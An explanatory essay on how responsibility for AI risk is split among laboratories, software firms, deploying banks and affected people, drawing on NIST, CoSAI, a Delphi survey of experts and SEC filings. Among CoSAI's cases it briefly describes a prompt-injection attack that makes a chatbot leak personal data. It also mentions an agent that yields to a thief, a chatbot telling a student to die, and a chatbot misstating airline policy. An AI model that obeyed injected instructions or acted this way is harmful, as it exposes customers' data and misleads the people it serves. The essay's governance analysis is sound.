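# How responsibility for AI risk is divided among developers, deployers and civil society

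## The parties, the risks and the meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for AI risk covers who must prevent harm from an AI system, who must explain any harm that occurs, and who must bear the cost. The division matters because many organisations that use AI did not build it. A hospital or bank buys a system from a software company, which has often rented the underlying model from one of a few large laboratories. Laws, court rulings, contracts, industry standards and companies' own risk departments each settle part of the division, but not always in the same way.

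### A bank, a software firm and a laboratory

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as answering questions, to answer calls from customers reporting stolen cards. The agent checks the caller's identity, freezes the card and orders a new one. The bank bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The model came from a frontier laboratory, a company working at the highest current level of AI capability.

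Gradient Labs, a London company whose founders used to run AI and data work at the online bank Monzo, sells agents of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026). The piece is promotional, so it is poor evidence of how well the agents perform, but it does show how the work is divided. OpenAI supplies the models. Gradient Labs chooses among them and runs more than fifteen automatic checks alongside each conversation, some of which are meant to detect callers trying to bypass identity verification. The bank chooses which kinds of customer problem the agent may handle, and can rehearse conversations before launch. In April 2026 Gradient Labs was moving much of its traffic onto newer OpenAI models, so the model behind a bank's service could change while the service was running.

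Now suppose that a thief rings the bank, gives half-right answers, and the agent accepts them and sends a replacement card to the thief's address. The parties are these:

| Party | Meaning | In the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An organisation that builds an AI model or system | The laboratory, which built the model, and the software firm, which built the agent |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority | The bank |
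| User | A person who interacts with the system | Whoever is on the phone, here the thief |
| Affected people | Those who bear the system's effects, whether or not they use it | The cardholder, and call-centre staff whose work the agent takes over |
| Civil society | Organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions and academic researchers | A consumer group that collects complaints |
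| Regulator | A public body that enforces rules | The financial and data protection authorities |

Sources use "deployer" differently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study of British and EU rules, reserve the term for the software firm in the middle and call the bank the "user". The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, calls the bank the deployer.

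One organisation can hold several roles. The software firm is the laboratory's customer and the bank's supplier. A bank that trains a model further on its own call records has done some of a developer's work, and a bank that builds everything in-house is both developer and deployer. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sets out seven arrangements that the Centre for European Policy Studies had identified. Responsibility is clearest in the in-house arrangement, because one company has the staff, the data and the control, and it becomes less clear with every extra supplier.

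A bank's cardholder has a contract with the bank and somebody to complain to, but people affected by other systems can have a much more distant relationship with them. Brown cites an American product that listens for gunshots. City officials usually ask for it in districts they consider most at risk of gun violence, which are often disproportionately Black and Latino. The residents do not operate the system, and the company treats its workings as a trade secret even when defence lawyers ask about them in court.

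### Having the task, answering for the harm, paying for it

"The bank is responsible" can mean three things. The first is that the bank had a task before any harm occurred, such as deciding whether a machine should replace customers' cards at all. The laboratory and the software firm had tasks too. The laboratory could test whether callers can talk the model out of its instructions, and the software firm could test whether the identity check works. The second meaning is that the bank must answer for what happened by explaining itself to the customer, a regulator or a court and accepting their judgment. The third is that the bank must pay for the harm.

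These responsibilities can fall on different parties. After the theft, the bank answers to the cardholder, who has no dealings with anyone else in the chain, and the bank probably pays first. Brown writes that companies selling products that contain AI will generally be legally liable for them, and that once a court or regulator has ordered compensation, these companies will try to recover some or all of it from their suppliers. Whether the bank recovers anything then depends largely on its contract with the software firm, and whether the firm does depends on its contract with the laboratory. The task that was neglected, however, may have been the laboratory's responsibility.

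An organisation that blames a machine for a decision still has a duty to answer for it. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

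The duty to pay is easier to shift to someone else. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, introduced terms on 24 November 2026 that make customers liable for mistakes by their own AI agents when they let those agents into their accounts. JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable (Hindustan Times, 2026). These warnings concern customers' own agents, so they would not settle the stolen-card case, where the agent is the bank's, but they show how a contract can put the cost on a person who probably did not build the agent and had little means of testing it.

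### Operational risk, and whose loss counts

A bank's risk managers would classify the misdirected card as operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, gave the term its official definition. In January 2001 it proposed that banks hold capital against dangers other than bad loans and market movements. Its *Operational Risk* (2001) adopted a definition already common in the industry: the risk of direct or indirect loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The current definition, in the Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023), drops "direct or indirect". It includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

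The loss in question is the bank's own. The 2001 proposal aimed to shield institutions, and it counted payments to third parties among an institution's losses, next to repair costs and write-downs. In the simplest of its methods the required capital was

K = α × GI

where K is the capital a bank must hold against operational risk, GI is its gross income and α is a percentage that regulators fix. Nothing in the formula depends on how customers fared. The more refined methods drew on banks' records of past losses, but a customer's harm enters those records only once it has become an expense for the bank. If the agent gave ten thousand customers wrong advice that cost each of them £20, and nobody complained, the bank would have no loss to record.

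Writing on AI uses a wider idea of risk. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, counts harm to people and ecosystems as well as to the organisation. British data protection law is similarly broad. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which Brown quotes, the vast majority of AI uses involving personal data require an assessment of the risks to individuals, including significant social or economic disadvantage. Operational risk in this wider sense is the chance of loss or harm to anyone from failures of systems, people or processes while AI is in use. A bank's risk department that has worked from the Basel definition may have years of data on the bank's own losses but very little on losses to others.

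### Voluntary frameworks and laws

The NIST framework is a risk management framework, a structured set of practices for finding, measuring and treating risks. Organisations usually adopt such frameworks by choice, and no authority fines a bank merely for declining. The data protection rule is a law, so it binds the bank whether or not the bank agrees.

Voluntary documents can acquire legal weight. Under the EU AI Act, if the developer of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, chooses to follow official European standards, authorities will presume that it complies with the Act. British regulators reach a similar result through guidance. Reed and colleagues point to enforcement policies which state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to put matters right for the future. Buyers can also press suppliers to meet voluntary standards. Brown describes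 a United States policy of limiting government purchases of critical software to products that meet NIST security standards.

### Who knows what

Regulation is generally based on the assumption that whoever carries out an activity can foresee and control its risks. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for AI supply chains, because different companies hold the knowledge and the control. A laboratory knows its model's limitations and how the model has failed in testing, but not how a given bank will use it. The laboratory can document a known bias in the training data, but it probably cannot predict how the effects of that bias will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The bank understands its own use of the agent best, but may know nothing of the failures the laboratory has already seen. The software firm has some of each kind of knowledge, but is often smaller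 and less technically capable than the laboratory.

In the stolen-card case, the laboratory might know that its model tends to give in to persistent callers. The bank might know that thieves have recently been calling with leaked personal details. Each fact looks tolerable alone, but someone who knew both would have expected the theft.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the bank may not know about a risk. Suppliers withhold information, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Some suppliers do not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody could have found them before the bank switched the agent on. Agents make this last problem worse because they choose how to reach the goal that the organisation using them sets.

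The bank could demand information in its contract, but it would have to know what to ask for, and the supplier would have to agree. Brown doubts, based on how cloud computing contracts work, that small companies can get custom terms from much larger suppliers. Reed and colleagues expect regulated firms to prefer monitoring their systems little so that they can plead ignorance, because close monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew of a fault. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, whose interviews with 27 AI practitioners Brown cites, found that the practitioners readily acknowledged harms but almost always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with them.

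When the software firm reaches the model through an API, an interface that passes queries to a model on the laboratory's machines, only the laboratory can repair a fault in the model itself. In a 2022 open letter, which Brown summarises, a group of European civil society organisations argued that moving every duty to the companies that use a model would make systems less safe, because those companies lack the skills and the access to alter it. The organisations still left human oversight and testing for the particular use with those companies.

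Reed and colleagues reach a similar position. They would keep the bank answerable first to the regulator and hold the others responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They reason from the law in four regulatory regimes and do not count how often missing information has led to harm. Microsoft funded the work, although the call to extend regulation to AI suppliers does not seem to favour the company.

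### Steel, car parts, cloud servers and graduates

People tend to use analogies with older industries to decide how large the laboratory's share of responsibility should be. On 19 October 2023, AI Singapore held a roundtable on how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. *Responsibility For AI* (Norhashim, 2023) records the comparisons that participants used, each of which suits one party or another. The participants came from industry, government and academia, with no mention of consumer groups or unions, and Google's charitable arm paid for the event. In Norhashim's summary, developers want to sell their models without significant liability for what deployers do, and deployers want no liability for what they cannot control.

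If a model is like a raw material or an operating system, the laboratory is responsible for little beyond its general soundness, just as a steelmaker is not responsible for every bridge built with its steel. If the model is like a component, the laboratory has designed a part whose properties shape the finished product, and a harmed customer might trace the fault past the bank and the software firm to the laboratory. Norhashim offers two criteria for choosing between these analogies: how much the developer's design choices alter what the final product does, and whether anyone else can discover the model's flaws. By the second criterion, developers of open-source models would have less liability because outsiders can inspect the models.

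The model in the bank case looks like a component on both counts, because outsiders cannot inspect it and it is not a commodity. Gradient Labs' chief scientist told OpenAI that no other supplier had met all of the firm's requirements. But the component analogy also gives duties to whoever assembles the parts. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case that Brown cites, New York's highest court held that a car maker could not sell a car without putting its components through "ordinary and simple tests". The software firm is in Buick's position, but no ordinary and simple test will show how a frontier model behaves on every call.

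Responsibility could be split by layers, as in cloud computing, where the provider secures its machines and the customer secures what it runs on them. The laboratory would then have a definite but limited share. Norhashim favours a similar form of shared responsibility, defined separately for each phase of a system's life because one company may be developer, deployer and user at once. By a related argument from data governance, whoever controls the training data bears its risks, so a bank that trains the model further takes on more of them. Both schemes work best when a fault can be traced to one part of the system, and are less useful when the model, the firm's instructions and the bank's procedure were each reasonable and failed only in combination.

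The last comparison is with a school, which teaches its graduates but is not responsible for what they do afterwards. Under this comparison, the developer has almost no responsibility after release. It fits open-source models best, because their licences commonly limit the developer's liability. It fits the bank's agent badly. Unlike a school whose graduates have left, the laboratory runs its model on every call and can watch for misuse, alter the model or withdraw it. A model also cannot be taken to court for wrongdoing, as a graduate can.

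## How voluntary frameworks assign tasks to each party

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, the most prominent American framework for managing AI risk, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts.

Governing means setting policies and lines of authority. The bank in the stolen-card case would need to do this, which includes deciding who may approve a new agent and who can switch it off. Mapping means working out where the system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. The bank would note that thieves have been calling with leaked personal details. Measuring means finding out how often things go wrong, for instance by having staff pose as thieves and counting how many get a card. Managing means acting on the results, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every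 card that goes to a new address. Governing continues throughout, while the other three functions can apply to one system at particular stages of its life.

### Ten kinds of task

The four functions describe what should be done but don't assign the work to particular organisations. NIST's *Appendix A* lists ten kinds of task and the professions that usually perform them, but leaves companies to divide the tasks among themselves. The last column below is therefore only one reasonable allocation.

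| Task | What it includes | Who would probably do it in the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Setting the system's purpose and requirements; gathering, cleaning and documenting data | The laboratory for the model, the software firm for the agent |
| Development | Creating, selecting, training and testing models | The laboratory, and the software firm when it chooses among models |
| Deployment | Piloting the system, checking that it works with older systems, ensuring legal compliance | The software firm and the bank |
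| Operation and monitoring | Running the system and regularly assessing its output and effects | The bank, with help from the software firm |
| Testing and validation | Checking assumptions, the model and the finished system; tracking incidents; arranging redress | All three, each for its own part |
| Human factors | Designing around the people involved and bringing them into the work | The software firm, with the bank's call-centre staff |
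| Domain expertise | Supplying knowledge of the industry | The bank's fraud specialists |
| Impact assessment | Examining bias, product safety, liability and security | The bank, with information from both suppliers |
| Procurement | Acquiring models, products or services from outside | The bank for the agent, the software firm for the model |
| Governance and oversight | Directing the organisation, with legal responsibility for it | Each company's senior management and board |

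Testing is the task most likely to cause trouble. NIST says the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be separate from those who test and evaluate it, but does not specify whether either group should work for the bank or for a supplier. Its single sentence on procurement covers who has the authority to buy but not what a buyer should ask. NIST warns that a supplier's technology may be opaque and that the supplier's risk tolerance, or how much risk it will accept, may differ from the buyer's. A software firm might accept one wrongly issued card in ten thousand calls when the bank would not.

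Affected people appear mainly in a second list, headed "additional" actors. Apart from outside suppliers, nobody on that list has a definite task. Civil society organisations, advocacy groups, researchers and trade associations may offer norms or guidance, and the general public may motivate what others do. In the main list, however, NIST counts members of affected communities among those who can take part in design, and human factors work includes encouraging users and other interested parties to get involved. The bank could therefore ask cardholders and call-centre staff how identity checks tend to go wrong before it buys the agent, but the framework gives them no way to insist on being asked.

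### One accountable party for each part

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, tries to name the parties that NIST leaves unnamed. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* on 26 May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses it, the information it handles, the application, the platform and the model. It also describes eight roles, including model provider, application developer, data provider and user. Its central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. Other parties can be "responsible", which in a responsibility table normally means that they do the work while the accountable party answers for it.

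In the stolen-card case, the laboratory would be accountable for the model's safety. The software firm would be accountable for the application's safety systems, which presumably include the identity check, although the bank would carry out part of that check. The bank would be accountable for its usage policy and staff training.

CoSAI describes a similar case in which an attacker gives a customer chatbot instructions that override its safeguards and make it reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for how easily such instructions can manipulate the model and for documenting the weakness. The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems isolated from one another, which limits the damage. The application developer should have checked the inputs and restricted the chatbot's access to data, and the organisation using the chatbot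 should have classified its data and prepared an incident plan. An investigator can then ask each company about its own controls, which is more useful than asking which other company was at fault.

CoSAI does not strictly follow its own rule. Its summary table for different types of cloud service marks many layers as "shared". For customers that rent only computing infrastructure, it marks every layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed, although the table's key defines those terms as opposites.

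Accountability also shifts as an agent becomes more independent. CoSAI grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user or the organisation using the agent is accountable for what it does. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or actively watches, the application developer is accountable instead. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares that accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform. The organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting its limits and deciding when a person steps in.

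The bank's agent sends out cards without asking anyone, so it is probably at level 4. Under this scheme, the more freedom the bank gives the agent, the less the bank answers for the agent's behaviour. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank answerable first to the regulator, however independent the agent is. CoSAI itself cites a Canadian case that supports their view, in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

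ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers a single organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI work. CoSAI offers its own tables as a way to meet clause 5.3 of the standard, which deals with roles and responsibilities. The standard can require the bank to decide who in the bank oversees the agent, but it does not specify whether the bank or the software firm should test the identity check.

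The three documents are less complementary than CoSAI suggests when it says that NIST covers what to do, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how to manage it, and CoSAI covers who does it. NIST spreads a task over many professions and possibly several companies, while CoSAI wants one party to answer for it. NIST also prefers some separation between those who test and those who validate, while CoSAI has the company that built a model validate it. CoSAI's scheme would be more useful to someone investigating the misdirected card, but it has no role for civil society or for people whom a system affects without their using it. The closest role is the user, who is supposed to follow the usage rules and report anomalies, but the user in the stolen-card case is the thief.

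### Shared responsibility and the hand-off

To settle who should have stopped the replacement card in the bank case, the parties need a list of controls and an owner for each one. People who work on AI governance often say that all parties share responsibility, which is true here in a weak sense but does not answer that question. Without the list, every company can agree with them and still expect another company to act.

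Tasks are most likely to be left undone at a hand-off, when one company's work becomes the input to another's. Suppose the laboratory replaces the model behind the bank's agent with a newer one that is better at most things but gives in sooner to persistent callers. Somebody should repeat the tests in which staff pose as thieves, but the laboratory does not know the bank's procedures. The software firm may assume that the laboratory has tested the new model, and the bank may assume that the agent still behaves as it did when last tested.

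NIST includes testing for periodic updates among the tasks of operation, but does not assign it to a particular company. CoSAI describes the same problem in healthcare, where organisations without clear assignments cannot tell who validates a model change. In this case, its tables would point to the software firm, as the party accountable for application safety systems, but the tables bind only companies that have agreed to them.

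One proposed remedy is a joint accountability agreement, in which companies, or separate teams within one company, divide the risk tasks among themselves. Ordinary contracts deal with price, specifications and legal liability but tend to leave out ethical risks. A joint accountability agreement would cover seven matters:

- roles, responsibilities and resources
- compliance with laws and regulations
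- a common framework for managing risk
- standards for safety, ethics and performance
- liability and accountability
- monitoring and audit
- what happens when the arrangement ends

The parties would also agree in advance on the consequences of a breach, from correcting a minor fault to ending the partnership or going to court.

In the proposal's example, which uses the NIST functions, the team that builds the model is responsible for most of the governing, mapping and measuring, a testing team for measuring and managing, and a security team for parts of governing and managing. Every function except mapping has two owners, so a useful agreement would have to be detailed enough to cover particular tests. The bank's agreement might require the laboratory to give thirty days' notice of a new model, the software firm to repeat the impostor tests within that time, and the bank to suspend card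 replacement if the results got worse.

Such agreements depend on trust and openness, which are often scarce between companies that guard their methods. A large laboratory also has little reason to negotiate one with each small customer, which is why Brown doubts that small companies can get custom terms from big suppliers. The cardholder would not be a party to the agreement and might never learn of it. So far, the case for these agreements rests on argument, and no trial has shown that they prevent harm.

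### Particular uses, systemic risks and flexible rules

Critics of model-centred governance argue that even a complete division of tasks can fail, because each company may reduce the risks in its own component without reducing the harm from the whole system. They would start from a harm, trace how people, procedures and software produce it together, and only then decide who should act. The bank would start with a card that reached the wrong person, and might find that the cheapest remedy is to text the customer's old phone number, which doesn't involve the model.

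These critics want deployers to assess and reduce only the risks of the particular uses they choose, not systemic risks or the full range of risks AI could pose. A bank can study card fraud, but it is badly placed to judge whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. They also want companies to bring in outsiders, because companies are not independent and do not represent the people they affect. One of their examples is sexual images made or shared without consent. Victims' organisations can identify abusive images, dataset suppliers can remove them before training, model developers can block similar outputs, and payment companies can cut off the sellers. No single company has the access, knowledge and trust of victims needed to do all of this.

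The narrower duty matches what a bank can do, but someone else then has to look for risks that don't show up in any single use. If fifty banks use the same model, a trick that works on one bank's agent may work on all of them, and reviewing one agent would not show that. Looking for such risks would fall to developers and public bodies, and the critics do not trust developers to do it alone.

Flexibility makes voluntary frameworks practical for small organisations. NIST designed its framework for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. A credit union with thirty employees cannot staff ten kinds of task, but it can choose the few that matter most for a system it has bought. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adds that general processes, such as assessing and reducing risks, may last longer than rules for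 specific technologies. It notes that drafting of the EU's AI Act began before the prominent advances in generative AI. It generally favours using law to set the direction and voluntary industry standards to deal with particular problems, because standards are easier to update.

Allison-Hope and colleagues base their advice on practical experience, selecting points they find themselves repeating to organisations. Four of the five contributors worked at Google at the time, and Google would benefit from a preference for voluntary standards. Their flexibility also lets an organisation choose which tasks to skip, and the easiest to skip are those not clearly assigned to anyone.

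Voluntary documents can also be slow to change. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. In mid-2026 *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST's main page on the subject, still described the 2023 version as under revision. NIST appears not to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the order. The revision could also change the task list, because NIST currently counts experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who design AI systems.

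NIST has extended the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a technology or sector. It released one for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for another, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, on 7 April 2026. NIST says this profile will point infrastructure operators to specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. These deployers would then have more specific guidance than the ten general tasks provide, but following it would still be voluntary.

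### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

None of these documents measures how much responsibility each party should have. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on that question of 272 specialists in 37 countries, conducted for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated how much responsibility seven kinds of party should have for 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received ratings from between 34 and 163 people.

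The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility in three parts. Obligation is the extent to which a party should lead efforts to address a risk. Capability is the extent to which it has the specialised skills and resources to do so. Causal influence is the extent to which it causes or contributes to the harm. Thompson puts these as questions in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation of the project: should the party address the risk, can it, and can its choices cause or reduce the harm?

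The answers can differ for the same party. In the stolen-card case, the laboratory is best able to repair the model, while the bank has a lot of causal influence because it chose to let an agent send out cards. The experts gave each party one overall rating covering all three parts, so a high rating does not show whether they thought the party ought to act, could act or was causing the problem.

Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Governance actors, the study's term for governments, regulators and standards bodies, also received a median of 4 or 5 on most risks. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers as having moderate to high responsibility across many risks. Affected people received a median of 2 or 3 on most risks. The paper is inconsistent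 about users, who have moderate responsibility at most in its results but moderate to high responsibility for many risks in its discussion.

The experts also rated vulnerability, which combines a party's exposure to AI with how badly a failure would hurt it. The order was nearly reversed, with users and affected people receiving median ratings of 4 or 5 on almost every risk. Developers typically received 3 or 4, because lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity can hurt them even when the direct harm falls on others. Companies that supply computing power and data received 2 on most risks.

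Thompson places parties on a grid of responsibility and vulnerability. A party with high responsibility and low vulnerability may invest too little in prevention, since others bear most of the harm. Parties with low responsibility and high vulnerability depend on others, like the cardholder, who can do little about the agent except complain. Saeri and colleagues note the same separation in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are the most exposed, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are the ones who prevent harm. Those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act. For AI, they find that such mechanisms are new or missing.

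Sharing responsibility among all parties can add layers of protection, so that one company catches what another misses. It can also create what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which no party ends up responsible. They want developers and governance actors to keep the primary responsibility and everyone else to add further protection. But they see a danger that the protections from developers and governance actors will weaken together, because competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to lobby for looser rules.

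The case for making developers responsible is strongest for the gravest risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI-specific precautions did not increase. A catastrophic outcome meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill in designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by deployers or users would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the worst of these harms. That is a reason to give deployers the narrower duty, at least for systemic risks. The percentages should be treated with caution because they are averages of personal judgments, and specialists in a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters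 do.

Some participants disagreed with the majority. One said users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than general-purpose developers, and compared the developer to a knife maker who could prevent stabbings only by selling blunt knives. Another assigned a large share of responsibility to cloud companies, because many application developers switch on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust it to work.

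The panel was not neutral or fully representative. Some members volunteered, 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and people who choose to work on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence over the analysis. As a deployer, the bank has an interest in a finding that places the main responsibility on developers and governments.

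Agreement was strongest about who was primarily responsible and weaker about who was moderately responsible, so the responsibility of deployers such as the bank is less certain than that of the laboratory. Saeri and colleagues attribute most disagreement about responsibility to values, such as how much weight to give the most immediate cause of a harm compared with earlier ones, a question that more data on AI failures would not settle.

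## How organisations decide which AI risks to handle first

A company that knows which risks it is responsible for may still lack the staff to deal with all of them. It then needs triage, which means ranking the risks and spending time and money on the most serious first. Under a voluntary framework, the company ranks the risks itself and decides how much risk to accept. The EU AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk regardless of the company's view, but it lets suppliers exempt some systems from that class through their own assessment.

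### From a list of systems to a record of remaining risk

*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the American framework from NIST, covers how to decide which risks to handle first. Its advice implies this order, though NIST does not number the steps: list the systems, describe the context of each, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, decide how much risk to tolerate, rank the risks, treat them, and record what risk remains. Suppose a firm uses four AI systems: a coding assistant for its programmers, a chatbot for its customers, a filter that screens job applications, and a program that schedules shifts.

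A firm begins by listing its AI systems. NIST only implies this step, by asking for clear guidelines on how to assess "each AI system" that an organisation develops or deploys. The list is easy to get wrong because a shift scheduler, for example, may have arrived as a new feature in payroll software that the firm bought years ago, in which case nobody approved it as an AI system.

Next, the firm describes where each system operates and whom it affects. NIST suggests a higher starting priority for systems that affect people, directly or indirectly, or that were trained on large amounts of sensitive personal data. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on data such as physical measurements can start lower. They still need regular review because they can have social or safety effects later. The hiring filter and the scheduler would therefore start near the top of the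 list, even though the people they affect may never use them and a rejected applicant probably does not know the filter exists.

The firm then estimates the risk. For NIST, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, including those for outsiders. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = p × L

where p is the chance that the system fails within a given period and L is the loss if it does. NIST does not prescribe this formula, and both numbers can be hard to obtain. The filter's supplier may measure errors differently from the firm, or may not reveal how it measures them. Results from a laboratory may not hold in use. The firm also needs to know how often human recruiters make the same mistakes, and the comparison is difficult because people and AI systems do the job in different ways. NIST warns that a risk nobody can measure is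 not necessarily either high or low. A firm that enters zero for every unknown will put the systems it understands least at the bottom of its list.

A firm sets a risk tolerance to decide which risks are acceptable. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe one. It expects organisations to follow any limits already set by laws, regulators or their industry, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. It gives no test of what is reasonable and accepts that tolerances will differ with an organisation's priorities and resources. Two firms could find the same error rate in the same hiring filter and make opposite decisions about it while both following the framework. Job applicants bear most of the harm from the filter's errors but have no say in either decision.

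Organisations use their risk estimates to decide which AI risks to handle first. The highest risks call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process, and low ones can wait. NIST also says that when a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. Stopping safely can take planning, since a firm that switched off its AI scheduler overnight might leave shifts uncovered.

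The rule has the same weakness as the tolerance it depends on, because the organisation that would lose money by stopping also decides whether it has to stop. The rule is hardest to avoid when severe harm is already occurring and outsiders can see it, and much easier to avoid when harm is still only a risk.

An organisation can treat a risk by reducing it, avoiding it, passing its cost to someone else or accepting it. A firm that uses an AI filter to screen job applications could have a recruiter read every application the filter rejects, stop using the filter, or buy insurance, which would protect the firm financially but wouldn't make the filter fairer to applicants.

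Some risk will remain whatever the firm does, and NIST points out that this residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities. NIST wants the system's supplier to document it, both to make the supplier think the risks through and to inform end users. For the hiring filter, the end user is the recruiter, and the advice on residual risk does not mention telling the applicants.

### Four systems and time to review two

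Suppose the firm can afford to review only two of its four systems this year. The figures below are invented. "Others" means customers, job applicants and the firm's own workers.

| System | Chance of failure in a year | Cost to the firm | Cost to others | Firm's expected loss | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 10% | £200,000 | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Customer chatbot | 20% | £50,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 |
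| Hiring filter | 5% | £100,000 | £1,900,000 | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Shift scheduler | 30% | £10,000 | £190,000 | £3,000 | £60,000 |

Two risk managers who agree on every probability and cost can still choose entirely different AI systems to review, depending on whose losses they count. One who counts only the firm's losses will review its coding assistant and chatbot, while one who counts everybody's losses will review its hiring filter and scheduler.

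If a review halves the chance of failure, reviewing the coding assistant and the chatbot would cut the firm's expected loss by £15,000 and other people's by £10,000. Reviewing the hiring filter and the scheduler would save the firm only £4,000 but save others £76,000. By choosing the second pair, the firm would give up £11,000 of its own expected savings to spare other people a further £66,000 in expected losses.

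NIST's AI Risk Management Framework includes harm to individuals and society in its definition of risk, but leaves each organisation to decide which risks are highest. A risk department that works from the Basel definition of operational risk could therefore consider only the organisation's own losses and believe that it had prioritised properly.

The choice would change if the firm expected to pay for some of the harm to others. Let s be the share of other people's losses that it expects to pay. Its own expected loss is then

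p × (F + s × O)

where F is the cost to the firm and O is the cost to others. The hiring filter enters the firm's top two once s passes about 7%. The scheduler enters only when s reaches about 30%, because its failures are frequent but individually much smaller. A modest prospect of lawsuits or fines could therefore get the filter reviewed while the scheduler still waited.

Even the wider ranking depends on guesses. If the hiring filter's annual chance of failure were 1.5% instead of 5%, its total expected loss would be £30,000, the same as the chatbot's and half the scheduler's. The firm could hardly tell from its own experience which rate is right, because the chance of five years without a failure is 77% at the higher rate and 93% at the lower one. The firm must also put a monetary value on the harm of losing a job offer to a faulty program, which has no market price.

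### What companies told investors about 1,901 incidents

Companies rarely publish their internal rankings of AI risks, so outsiders have to look for indirect evidence, such as legally required risk disclosures. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these disclosures covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

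Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had an annual filing from before the event and another periodic filing from after it. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it disclosed the risk or reported the incident in its next filing.

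Allmendinger and colleagues compared the two sets of documents by sorting both into the same 24 types of risk. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model independently repeated the work on samples, and a person checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement between the person and the main model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

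Two incidents from November 2024 show how incidents were matched to risk disclosures. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in either filing.

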